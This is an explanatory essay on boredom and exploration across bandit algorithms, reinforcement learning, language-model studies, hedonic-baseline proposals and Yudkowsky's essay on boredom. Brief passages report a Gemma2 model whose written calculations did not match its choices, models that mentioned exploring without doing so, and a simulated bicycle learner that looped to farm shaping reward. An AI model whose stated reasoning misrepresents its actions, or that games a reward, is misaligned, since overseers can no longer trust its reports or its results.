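A diner who always chooses the more enjoyable meal will eat the favorite every second day, because after one plain meal the favorite is worth 7 and the plain meal is worth 5. The average is (7 + 5)/2 = 6. Eating the favorite every third day raises its value to 11 and the average to (11 + 5 + 5)/3 = 7, the best possible. Eating it every fourth day gives 6.75. The diner therefore does better by skipping the favorite on a day when it is already the more attractive meal.

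Finding the best rotation is harder with many options. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis* describes a result by Kleinberg and Immorlica for options that recover quickly at first and then more slowly. With ten such options, some repeating schedule of at least 100 steps achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible average. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) uses a more general model, which also covers options that are unavailable for some time after each use.

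An internal signal can produce the same rotation. Suppose the diner's appetite accurately predicts how much they would enjoy the favorite, and they eat it only when it would be worth at least 11. They will eat it every third day without counting days. The two rules differ when the dish changes. In the middle column of the table, recovery takes about twice as long, so the dish is worth 1, 4, 7, 9, 11, 11.5 and 12 after one to seven days.

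| Average enjoyment per day | As expected | Slower recovery | Favorite always worth 2 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it every third day | 7 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Eat it when it would be worth at least 11 | 7 | 6.2 | 5 |

The appetite rule works better when recovery is slower, because the diner waits longer. But if the dish becomes slightly worse, it never reaches 11 again and the diner eats plain meals forever, while the fixed rotation still works well. To prevent this, the appetite rule would need a standard that gradually fell while the diner waited, as an aspiration level might.

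### Choosing when to explore

Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When Should Agents Explore?*, separate the question of when an agent should explore from the more usual questions of how much it should explore and how it should choose what to try. They use the example of learning to ride a bicycle, for which people set aside a longer period to practice. Someone who turned a pedal once every few minutes while doing other things wouldn't learn much, but an agent that occasionally makes a single random move explores in a similar way.

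Their agents have an exploit mode, in which they pursue the score, and an explore mode, in which they either move at random or pursue only a reward for novelty. Blind switching changes mode after a fixed number of steps or with a fixed probability at each step. Informed switching depends on the agent's own state, in this case on how far its predictions of reward have turned out to be wrong. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the trigger is the size of this difference:

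value predicted some steps ago − (reward received since then + value predicted now)

If the agent predicted 10 points, has since received 2 and now predicts another 5, the difference is 3. A larger difference makes the agent more likely to start exploring. This is almost the reverse of accounts that link boredom to low prediction error. The trigger responds to failed predictions, so it would do little to prompt an agent to leave a predictable but inferior option.

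Pîslar and colleagues use a method they call homeostasis, which automatically adjusts the trigger so that exploration begins at a chosen average rate, such as once every 100 steps. The designer doesn't have to know how large the errors will be in each game, but the adjustment alone would keep the agent exploring at the same rate even after its errors had become very small. A separate bandit algorithm can correct this by choosing among several rates based on the scores they produce.

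The agents played seven Atari games, with three runs of each. Overall, exploring for a stretch within a game worked better than making isolated exploratory moves or exploring for whole games. The amount of exploration alone didn't predict the score, so timing mattered.

The evidence for informed switching is weaker. In one comparison, agents explored on 10 percent of steps, in bursts of ten. The informed agents concentrated these bursts in certain parts of the game and scored better on *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*. But in a broader comparison, where bandit algorithms adjusted the timing, the informed trigger clearly beat its blind equivalent only on *Frostbite*. Among agents that explored at random in *Phoenix*, only a blind one with adjustable timing escaped a poor strategy. Starting in explore mode helped in some games and hurt in others.

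Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, had already combined an internal signal with a separate controller. It was the first program to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection. It learned a range of strategies, each with its own weights for novelty and distant rewards. The controller, a bandit algorithm, chose which strategy to use in each game based on recent scores. The novelty reward guided where the agent explored, and the controller set how much that reward counted. This addresses the problem of an agent that is too restless or not curious enough because its designer fixed that weight in advance.

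### Do separate goals remove the dilemma?

If an agent has two modes, it can also have a different goal in each. Peterson and Verstynen (2019), in *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that this removes the conflict between exploration and exploitation. Their agent explores only for information and exploits only for reward, according to a simple rule:

explore if E − η > R, and otherwise exploit

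R is the reward and E is the value of information, which depends on how much an observation changes the agent's memory. E falls toward zero as the agent learns. η is called a boredom threshold because it stops the agent from exploring for tiny amounts of information.

A longer version, *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2022), which had not been peer reviewed, compares this agent with seven others on bandit tasks. The agent matched or beat the others, but most of its gains were small. Its gain was large on a task in which the best arm's payouts fell during the first 20 trials and later recovered, because the other agents did little better than chance. The agent was also much less sensitive to its settings, which is an advantage when a designer knows little about the environment.

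We can test the larger claim on the visitor choosing between a familiar restaurant worth 0.6 an evening and a new one equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1. By a standard measure, learning which value is correct provides ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information. With η at zero, a visitor following the rule picks the new restaurant because 0.69 is more than 0.6. This holds even on the last evening, when the information is useless and the new restaurant is worth 0.1 less on average than the familiar one.

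Suppose the visitor measures enjoyment on a scale ten times as large, so that the familiar restaurant is worth 6 and the new one is worth 9 or 1. The problem is the same, but 0.69 is less than 6, so the visitor never tries the new restaurant, which is a serious mistake with eleven evenings left.

A different η could correct either mistake. But to choose it, the visitor would have to work out how much the information will improve later meals, which is the problem the rule was supposed to avoid. Peterson and Verstynen admit they can't derive the right threshold for a given environment, and that they "might have cheated" by replacing the original problem with an easier one. Their rule may be a good way to explore, but it doesn't remove the dilemma for an agent that ultimately wants reward.

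*Merits of curiosity* (2024) simulated agents with six internal rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain, and found that the best one depended heavily on the structure of the environment and the goal of exploration.

The 2019 proof also assumes that time is unlimited and that no reward is certain. If a reward were certain, the agent could find an arm that always gave a reward and never explore again. Peterson and Verstynen suggest that the value of a reward could decline with repeated exposure, which is close to hedonic adaptation.

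Under their rule, adaptation would give the agent a reason to explore, which it doesn't do when an agent compares only rewards. Getting used to a job may make other jobs look less attractive by the same amount, but it doesn't reduce what someone could learn by trying one. As the felt reward fell, information would eventually outweigh it. Once there was little left to learn, E would fall below η and the agent would stop exploring, even if its reward felt small. This would avoid the permanent urge to search that adaptation produces when people search whenever they feel dissatisfied. This role for adaptation is only a suggestion, and the 2019 paper doesn't test it.

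### Language models that settle too early

Language models also have to explore when they try several approaches to a task. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on bandit problems described in words. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of past results prepared by an outside program.

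Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined failures in Gemma2, a family of small and medium-sized models from Google. With ten arms and 50 plays, the smallest model tried only four arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The models tried almost no new arms after the first ten plays. The smallest also tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history, even if that action gave low rewards.

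A model given the right rule may still not follow it. Schmied and colleagues told the largest Gemma2 model to write out the upper confidence bound algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the best arm in 87 percent of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose experiments using seven existing datasets in areas such as protein design. The models mentioned exploration in their written reasoning in 92 percent of cases, but their choices stayed close to candidates they had already seen. Whether a model said it intended to explore did not correlate with how novel its choices were.

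The models did explore when Akke and colleagues removed the history of earlier results from the prompt, which suggests that the models relied too heavily on the examples they were shown. But an agent needs those results to exploit what it has learned, so removing them is not a complete solution. Giving the models a tool that estimated uncertainty helped, but their choices were still only about as novel as those of a statistical method that doesn't seek uncertainty.

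The same tendency appears when models choose whom to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents repeatedly chose which of two other agents to delegate work to. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, they usually committed to one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one.

Exploration works better when it is supplied from outside. When Schmied and colleagues made the largest Gemma2 model try every arm once at the start, it almost matched the upper confidence bound rule, so it could use information well once it had it. Adding a reward of 1 for every untried action during training raised the share of arms the smallest model tried from 50 to 70 percent. Training that model on examples of the upper confidence bound rule also brought its results close to the rule's.

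Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested a schedule that needs no further training. Their program prompts a model for a list of possible actions and scores each by how probable the model's wording is. It chooses almost at random at first, then increasingly favors the action with the highest score. They compared this with changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it selects words. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on a task with five options, one with an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4.

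| | Plays on the best arm | Runs that never chose it in the second half | Regret after 500 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 10% | 90% | 90.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 13% | 85% | 86.9 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 68% | 0% | 34.6 |
| Explicit schedule | 70% | 0% | 28.7 |
| Upper confidence bound | 82% | 1% | 17.6 |

At ordinary temperatures, the language model did slightly worse than a player choosing at random, who would have a regret of about 80. Its results come from only 20 runs. At temperature 0, the model seems to have picked one arm and stayed with it, and that arm was the best one in only two runs.

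Another solution is to have a language model suggest a short list of options and let a standard bandit algorithm choose among them. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) recommends this after testing models including GPT-5.2. The models could pick the best action from past results in small tasks but did worse in moderately large ones. Having a model suggest the options worked far better than a method without a language model.

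### Losing variety during training

A model also explores during reinforcement learning, because it learns only from the answers it produces. Researchers usually measure the variety of its output by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next word. Entropy is zero when the model is certain to choose one word and highest when all words are equally likely.

Training makes successful answers more probable, which leaves the model fewer chances to discover others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. If every choice were between two words, the agent would have gone from choosing the less likely word about 5 percent of the time to about 1 percent. The developers tried to correct this, but later versions overshot in the other direction.

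This collapse can stop learning. For example, group relative policy optimization learns little or nothing from a group of nearly identical answers. *STARE* (2026) reports that this limits the number of useful training steps, and that raising the temperature only delays the collapse.

One remedy is to add an entropy term, α × entropy, to the reward. Suppose one answer is worth 1 and another 0. With α = 0.5, the best policy under the new reward still gives the worse answer 12 percent of the time. With α = 0.1, it does so less than once in 20,000 tries. But if the better answer were worth only 0.1, the best policy with α = 0.1 would give the worse answer 27 percent of the time. The right weight therefore depends on the size of the rewards.

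*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed weight isn't enough to prevent collapse. It also describes an alternative, a bonus on final answers similar to the upper confidence bound rule, which encourages the model to reach different answers rather than just vary its wording. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that entropy terms can make training unstable and limit how much the reward improves.

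Developers can also monitor entropy and adjust the training as it changes. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way performed better in the end and remained able to learn in new environments. The controller here acts on a quantity inside the model, much as in the thermostat account of boredom.

But entropy is an imperfect guide to useful variety. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy may fall because a model has lost good solutions, but also because it has stopped making errors or using redundant wording. A controller that always restored entropy could therefore bring back errors.

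### Four points of comparison

| | Explicit schedule | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Very little for a timer, much more for exact planning | Little for a running average, more for a learned measure of novelty |
| Knowledge required | Time remaining, size of differences or speed of change | A suitable speed, threshold and weight |
| When assumptions are wrong | Continues as planned | Can respond, but sometimes to the wrong thing |
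| Inspection and adjustment | Designers can read and change the rule | Designers often have to infer its effects from behavior |

Neither explicit schedules nor internal signals always take less computation. A timer and a running average both need almost none. The upper confidence bound rule also needs little with ten arms, but it requires a count for every option, which is impractical when the options are all the sentences a language model might write. A learned signal can treat similar situations alike, so it doesn't need a separate count for each. But Pîslar and colleagues had to train an additional network to measure novelty, and Dubey and colleagues had to search through many settings to find a good aspiration.

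A schedule and an internal signal may also require similar knowledge, but that knowledge can come from different sources. A schedule's designer has to supply the time remaining or the speed of change. Natural selection may have built such knowledge into how quickly humans adapt, but that speed would suit past environments better than new ones. An outside controller can instead learn the settings if it gets enough feedback. Agent57 could get that feedback by trying different settings over many games, but someone choosing a career can't repeat the choice that often.

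A fixed schedule works worst when the need to explore arises unpredictably. In text adventures, where a player types commands and may get stuck at any point, Gurjar and colleagues found that the schedule that had worked well in the bandit was substantially less effective than letting the model decide at each step whether to explore. When Llama could decide, it repeated an action in the same situation 185 times in one set of games, compared with more than 600 times under ordinary prompting. It escaped 19.5 percent of these loops, compared with at most 3.6 percent under the other methods. The model made these decisions because a prompt asked it to, so they aren't evidence of boredom. Gurjar and colleagues suggest that a loop detector might work even better.

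A signal that responds to the agent's state can also respond to something irrelevant, such as random numbers on a television. A schedule that sets aside 10 percent of the agent's time for exploration limits how much time the agent can lose to such distractions. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this budget may be easier to adjust than the weight on an internal reward, because the scale of rewards can differ between tasks and change during training.

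An explicit schedule is easier to inspect than an internal signal only if something outside the model carries it out. Anyone reading the Gemma2 model's calculations would have thought it was following the upper confidence bound algorithm, but it usually wasn't. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that a model whose answers have lost their variety may still produce answers that each score highly, so developers have to compare many answers to notice that it has stopped exploring.

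## Could the hedonic baseline be raised without losing the drive to improve?

Dubey and colleagues' best agents were dissatisfied for much of their lives, but an agent with optimistic starting estimates could have made the same choices without the dissatisfaction. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce similarly argues that motivation in people and other animals requires some experiences to feel better than others, but doesn't require any of them to feel bad. If he is right, people could have a much higher hedonic baseline and still want to improve their lives.

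### Gradients of well-being

Pearce predicts that genetic engineering will replace suffering with "gradients of bliss", so that a bad day would still feel good, but less good than other days. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), adapted from two of his talks, considers a different approach, in which electrodes keep people constantly blissful by stimulating the brain's pleasure centers. They would feel wonderful whatever they did, so they would have no reason to respond to their surroundings or raise children.

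The talks propose keeping adaptation and raising the level that people return to. In Frederick and Loewenstein's formula, feeling = C + (X − AL), this means raising C. If C were 10, the encyclopedia salesman's best day would feel like +18 and his worst like +6. He would still prefer the better day by 12 points.

The talks on HedWeb cite "hyperthymic" people, who are nearly always very happy but still respond to events, as evidence that such minds are possible. The talks also claim that happier people explore more and are therefore less likely to get stuck in a rut, but cite no study that shows this.

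Pearce describes a stronger version of the hedonic treadmill than the evidence supports. He writes, for example, that winning the lottery doesn't make people lastingly happier. But his proposal requires only that people have a baseline and that someone could find a way to raise it, so it doesn't depend on complete adaptation.

### Adding the same amount to every reward

We can state the argument exactly for an agent whose task never ends. Suppose each later reward counts for g times as much as the one before, and we add c to every reward. The long-run value of every action then rises by

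c + gc + g²c + … = c / (1 − g)

With g = 0.99 and c = 1, everything rises by 100. Suppose an agent can choose between two jobs that last forever.

| | Reward per step | Long-run value | Long-run value after adding 1 to every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse job | −0.6 | −60 | 40 |
| Better job | −0.2 | −20 | 80 |

The change makes both jobs feel good instead of bad, but the better job is still worth 40 more. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest value will therefore behave as it did before.

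### Other harmless changes

Engineers often guide a learner with extra rewards, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach the wrong behavior. When Randløv and Alstrøm taught a program to ride a simulated bicycle, they rewarded it for progress toward a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid such mistakes. The designer gives every situation a number called its potential, Φ, and adds

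extra reward = g × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

For example, suppose a valley has a potential of 0, a ridge 10 and a summit 20. Ignoring discounting, a hiker gets an extra +10 for reaching the ridge, another +10 for reaching the summit, and −20 for returning to the valley. These add up to zero, so the hiker gains no extra reward by going in circles. With discounting, the extra rewards along any endless route add up to minus the potential of the starting point. That sum is the same for every action the hiker could take there, so it can't change which action is best.

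Suppose someone tries to make the hiker happier by removing the −20. The hiker can then earn +20 on every round trip and may never do anything else. Removing only the disappointments changes what an agent does, but raising every feeling by the same amount may not.

Adding a constant is a special case of this formula. If every situation has a potential of −100 and g = 0.99, the extra reward is always −99 + 100 = 1. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes that follow this formula are the only ones that are safe in every environment. Other changes may also be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set.

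Engineers don't always need this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler extra rewards that lack it.

### Tasks that can end

The argument can fail if the agent can end its task. Suppose an agent can finish a job at any time for a reward of 10, after which it receives nothing more. Until then it receives 0 per step. It does best to finish immediately. If we add 1 to every reward, finishing immediately is worth 11, but never finishing is worth 100. Even adding 0.11 per step makes the agent put off finishing forever.

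The potential formula corrects this. The end of a task must have a potential of 0, so the extra reward for finishing is 0 + 100 = 100, which compensates the agent for the happiness it would have had by continuing. Finishing immediately is then worth 110, so the agent has no reason to delay.

A person with a higher baseline usually wouldn't need such compensation, because they would still be happy after finishing a job. But they would have more to lose by dying. Suppose someone's present life is worth 1 per step, and an expedition has a 10 percent chance of killing them but would otherwise raise this to 1.2. With g = 0.99, staying home is worth 100 and going is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108, so they go. If we add 1 to every reward, staying is worth 200 and going is worth 0.9 × 220 = 198, so they stay home. A higher baseline could therefore reduce dangerous exploration even if it had no effect on safe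 exploration.

### Learners that start with zero estimates

A higher baseline can also stop an agent from exploring if the agent doesn't expect it. In Dubey and colleagues' corridor, for example, the agent starts at place 1, with food three places ahead, and always goes to the highest-rated place within reach.

| Reward at empty places | Reward at food | Starting ratings | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
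| −0.95 | +0.05 | 0 | Reaches the food in three moves |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Stays at place 1 forever |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Wanders, taking 18 moves on average to reach the food |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Reaches the food in three moves |

In the second row, the agent's rating of place 1 rises above 0 after one visit. Every other place is still rated 0, so the agent stays there. In the last row, the agent expects every place to be as good as the food and keeps moving until it finds one that is. It explores as efficiently as the dissatisfied agent, although every reward it receives is positive.

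This agent receives 1 at each empty place but had expected 2. If happiness depends on how outcomes compare with expectations, as Blain and Rutledge's results suggest, the agent might still be disappointed. To prevent this, its designer would have to add the constant to the feeling itself, as in the salesman's case.

Someone whose baseline rose in midlife could face the problem in the second row. Their current activities would feel better than before, but they might still expect untried ones to feel the way such things used to. They would then have less reason to try anything new until they realized that new activities would feel better too.

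### Ceilings and small differences

Feelings may also have a maximum. If they can't exceed 10, raising everything by 4 turns a 5 and a 7 into a 9 and a 10, so half the difference between them disappears. The hunter-gatherer to whom every large harvest felt equally wonderful had the same problem.

Compressing the scale avoids the ceiling but makes differences smaller. Suppose we fit feelings from 0 to 10 into the range from 5 to 10. Two options that were 1.5 points apart are now 0.75 apart, and someone who can't notice differences smaller than 1 point can no longer tell which is better. They would still notice large improvements, but they might stop making small ones.

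A higher baseline could make differences between feelings harder to notice, even without a ceiling. In many of the senses, the smallest noticeable difference grows with the strength of the stimulus, so an extra candle is easy to notice in a dark room but not in a bright one. If feelings worked the same way, preserving people's choices would require widening the gaps between feelings as well as raising them all.

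### Do the happiest people achieve the most?

If being very happy weakened the drive to improve, the happiest people might achieve less than moderately happy people. Oishi, Diener and Lucas (2007), in *The Optimum Level of Well-Being*, looked for this pattern in a survey of 118,519 people in 96 countries and regions. The table gives some of the averages for men, and the pattern for women was similar.

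| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | Income (1 = poorest tenth of the country, 10 = richest) | Kinds of political action taken, out of 5 | Kinds of volunteer work, out of 15 | In a stable relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 70% |
| 8 | 5.37 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 73% |
| 9 | 5.58 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 76% |
| 10 | 4.88 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 76% |

Completely satisfied men earned less and took less political action than men who were slightly less satisfied. But they did more volunteer work and were just as likely to be in a stable relationship.

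Other data suggest that this isn't only because high earners become harder to satisfy. One study followed students who entered mostly elite American colleges in 1976. Those who rated their cheerfulness as above average earned $66,144 a year in 1995, compared with $62,681 for those who put themselves in the top tenth and $54,318 for those in the bottom tenth. In German and British panel data, the most satisfied people also earned less some years later than those who were slightly less satisfied, even after Oishi and colleagues controlled for earlier salaries.

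They suggest that slight dissatisfaction encourages people to look for a better job or more education, but also, if they are in a relationship, for another partner. If so, contentment reduces exploration in both cases but does harm only where exploring would have been worthwhile. Background also seems to matter, since among students with affluent parents, the most cheerful earned the most.

These findings are only weak evidence against Pearce's proposal. They are correlations, and very happy people may earn less because they care less about money. The difference was also small in the American study, where the most cheerful students earned about 5 percent less than the next group and still much more than the least cheerful. Most importantly, people who rate their lives 10 out of 10 may be reporting that they see nothing to improve. Someone with a high baseline could feel happy nearly all the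 time and still give their life an 8 because they wanted a better job.

### A woman who feels almost no pain

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish patient whose genes seem to have removed much of her suffering. At 66, she rated her pain as 0 out of 10 after a hand operation that is normally painful. She later had the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires. The researchers describe her as happy and optimistic.

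She is missing part of a gene called FAAH-OUT and also has a common variant of the neighboring FAAH gene. FAAH produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than the blood of four other people. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) made a similar deletion in human cells, which roughly halved FAAH expression.

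Her case shows that someone can live an active life and raise two children with very little pain or anxiety. But she often burned herself and sometimes noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning. She felt no pain from a badly deteriorated hip. She also had memory lapses and said she never panicked, even in a road accident.

She seems to have lost much of the difference in feeling between a burn and a warm cup, whereas Pearce proposes moving the whole range of feelings upward. If that had happened to her, the burn would still have felt noticeably less pleasant than the cup, and she would have pulled her hand away. According to the talks on HedWeb, people would need a substitute for pain that did the same job without hurting.

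The report also doesn't cover whether she explores less than other people or has less drive to improve her life, and one patient couldn't settle that question. Her condition has also proved difficult to reproduce with medicine. As of 2023, no drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme had reached the clinic, according to Mikaeili and colleagues.

### When mood stops tracking events

People with mania can have a very high mood and plenty of drive but still make bad decisions. Pearce describes people with euphoric mania as sleepless and hyperactive, with racing thoughts, grandiose ideas and a tendency to spend recklessly. They find it hard to believe that anything is wrong because "everything feels utterly right."

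A gambler in this state may enjoy losing almost as much as winning. They have enough energy to try something else but feel no urge to stop gambling. A higher baseline is therefore useful only if losses still feel worse than wins. According to Eldar and colleagues' account of mood, high spirits could also make the gambler expect too much from the next bet.

Mania affects sleep, energy and self-control as well as mood, so the bad judgment seen in mania may not be caused by raised mood. Pearce distinguishes mania from hyperthymia, in which people are unusually happy without being manic. To test his proposal, researchers could give hyperthymic people and others the same bandit games, in which some arms suddenly become worse. If the hyperthymic people were happier throughout but left the worse arms just as quickly, a high baseline would not have made them less responsive to the change.

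### Designing digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that boredom and tolerance gradually reduce people's delight in repeated or lasting pleasures. They suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds, meaning machines with conscious experiences, so that intense pleasure lasts.

An agent with a higher baseline, C, and the same speed of adaptation could still notice when its circumstances changed. An agent that adapted more slowly might enjoy good fortune for longer but also take longer to lower its standards when conditions got worse. In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, an agent that didn't adapt at all kept returning to a place long after the food had gone.

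Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that designers could widen the range of feelings, which would help with the ceiling. They argue that evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments, for example in a fire, while no single meal brings a comparable benefit. Designers could instead make the best pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

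It may be hard to check whether a digital mind's hedonic baseline has been raised. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, adding a constant to an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't affect its choices. Two digital minds could therefore behave identically even if one was always happy and the other always miserable.

### Three ways to retune boredom

Shulman and Bostrom discuss loosening boredom in general, but a designer could change the level of boredom at which an agent leaves an activity, how quickly boredom builds, or which activities count as the same. Suppose each repetition adds a fixed amount to an agent's boredom, and the agent leaves when its boredom reaches a threshold. The last column of the table is the sum of the agent's boredom levels after each repetition.

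| Boredom added per repetition | Threshold for leaving | Repetitions before leaving | Total boredom felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

Doubling the boredom threshold and halving the speed at which boredom builds both make the agent stay twice as long, but with the higher threshold the agent feels twice as much boredom. It may also take longer to recover. If boredom falls by 1 with each step away, an agent that leaves at 20 needs 20 steps to recover fully, compared with 10 steps for one that leaves at 10.

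In the last row, the speed and the threshold are both a tenth of their original values. The agent leaves at the same time as in the first row but feels only a tenth as much boredom. This is the most promising way to reduce suffering without affecting exploration, although the agent has to be able to notice very small amounts of boredom.

A threshold could also depend on whether the agent has an alternative. Boredom does little for a patient who has to lie still for an hour. Raising the threshold for leaving wouldn't help the patient, but a boredom signal that stayed off until an alternative appeared would. However, an agent with such a signal might not look for alternatives it didn't already know about.

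Changing what counts as repetition affects both when the agent leaves and where it goes next. Suppose a chess player gets bored after ten repetitions and uses five openings equally often.

| What counts as the same | When the player gets bored of chess |
|---|---|
| Any board game | After ten board games, even if some were checkers |
| Any game of chess | After ten games of chess |
| Any game with the same opening | After about 50 games of chess |
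| Only a game with exactly the same moves | Almost never |

A bored chess player who sees all board games as the same has to find a different kind of activity, while one who sees only chess games as the same can switch to checkers. A player who treats every new sequence of moves as a new experience may never leave chess, even after they have stopped learning. An agent that treats every random number on a television as new has the same problem.

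The most useful setting would group experiences from which the agent learns the same thing. A beginner may learn very different lessons from two games with the same opening, while an expert may learn almost nothing new from them. The right setting therefore changes as the agent learns, so a designer couldn't choose it just once.

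## Would agents that redesign themselves under competition keep boredom?

An agent that could rewrite its own program might delete its boredom altogether. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that an efficient agent would usually have nothing like human boredom. This worries him because he considers boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, one of the human qualities that a worthwhile future most needs.

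His example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of its resources into finding better ways to make paperclips and gather raw material. As improvements become harder to find, it shifts resources from searching to production, and it ends up repeating the best method it has found. The repetition doesn't count against the method, because the machine's goal depends only on the number of paperclips.

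Yudkowsky thinks humans evolved a liking for novelty because it led their ancestors to explore. But people inherited the liking itself, so they want new experiences even when they have no use for them, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception. Novelty, which once had only instrumental value as a means to other things, now has terminal value for humans, meaning that they want it for its own sake. In his view, an efficient agent would still explore, but only as much as was worthwhile, and it might often learn with less effort by reasoning than by trying things.

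### What should become boring

Yudkowsky doesn't want people to get bored of everything they repeat. He distinguishes three levels of activity.

| Level | Examples | Should repetition become boring? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Breathing, cell division | No, because other activities depend on it and can't avoid repeating it |
| Middle | Playing one level of a video game | Yes, once it has nothing new to teach |
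| High | Thinking, learning from evidence, caring about other minds | No, because it leaves room for endless variety |

To illustrate the high level, he imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each one looks different. It then gains access to its own code and sees that it has always run the same few routines. If it got bored of those routines, it would lose interest in every possible game. A person who got bored of learning from evidence would be even worse off, because they might start believing things at random for variety.

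At the middle level, he counts an activity as novel if it teaches something that the person's earlier insights don't cover, so changing the color of a few pixels doesn't make a game level new. He acknowledges that the human brain probably relies on cruder cues, such as predictability and repetition, and that he is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run.

Some readers of the post proposed the simpler rule that an activity isn't boring if it serves a goal. Players don't tire of making Mario jump, for example, because jumping gets them to new places. This fits the finding that a donation to charity made a dull task less boring. But serving a goal can't always be enough, because people on assembly lines get bored even though the work pays their rent.

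### Three replies

Tim Tyler, a commenter on the post, replied that boredom is a universal instrumental value. He argued that any agent searching a large set of possibilities does badly if it keeps testing the same few, so it will tend to move on from them. In his view, the paperclip machine stops exploring only because Yudkowsky's example lets it run out of things to find. Yudkowsky later answered that the best solution to the exploration problem doesn't resemble human boredom and would lead to a future people would find worthless. Tyler complained that this was an assertion rather than an argument.

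Another critic argued that if human boredom approximates the best way to search, a more intelligent agent should have a better version of it rather than none. The argument drew on Lévy flights, an efficient form of random search that combines many short moves with occasional very long ones. In one version, a tenth of moves are at least ten times the minimum length and a hundredth are at least a hundred times the minimum. Fruit flies and coast guards both use Lévy flights.

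However, Lévy flights work well only in certain conditions, such as when targets are rare and the searcher doesn't know where they are. For example, a coast guard that receives a distress signal goes straight to the boat. A searcher can also make Lévy flights by drawing the length of each move at random, without becoming less satisfied with where it is. The example supports Tyler's claim that efficient agents explore, but it doesn't show that they need boredom to explore.

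The economist Robin Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky had described humans correctly. He observed that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year. When they do want something new, such as a car or a promotion, they often want it for status rather than for anything they expect to learn. One commenter replied that such lives only look repetitive from a distance, since even these people don't watch the same film on every trip to the cinema. Another pointed out that some players enjoy the same racing game thousands of times while others always want the latest adventure. That could mean people differ in how much novelty they want, or that the racing fans notice differences that others miss.

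### Behavior, feeling and value

Participants in this debate use "boredom" to mean different things. Boredom as behavior is a tendency to leave an activity after repeating it. Boredom as a feeling is the unpleasant state people report in waiting rooms. Boredom as a terminal value is a preference for a life that contains new things, whether or not they are useful.

An agent could move on from familiar options, feel bored, or value variety without doing the other two. A program following the upper confidence bound rule moves on from a well-tested option and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. A patient confined to bed feels bored but doesn't leave. Someone else may value variety so much that they plan for it and are never bored.

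| Dispute | Kind of boredom at issue | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does every efficient agent get bored? | Tyler means behavior, Yudkowsky means terminal value | Both can be right, since an agent can leave exhausted options without valuing novelty for itself |
| Do people value novelty for itself? | Terminal value | Choices in which novelty brings neither status nor useful knowledge |
| Would people lose anything if boredom stopped being unpleasant? | Feeling | Whether they still sought out new things |

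Students in a study by Geana and colleagues gave up money to play games that taught them nothing useful. This is some evidence on Hanson's question, since nobody would probably have admired them for it. But the students may not have valued novelty for itself, because a signal that normally serves some other goal would produce the same choices if it misfired.

People can't easily suppress boredom when it drives them to seek useless knowledge, but an agent that can rewrite itself could. Whether it did so would help show why it seeks novelty. An agent that wanted novelty only as a means to something else would suppress the urge in those cases, while one that valued novelty for itself would see nothing to correct.

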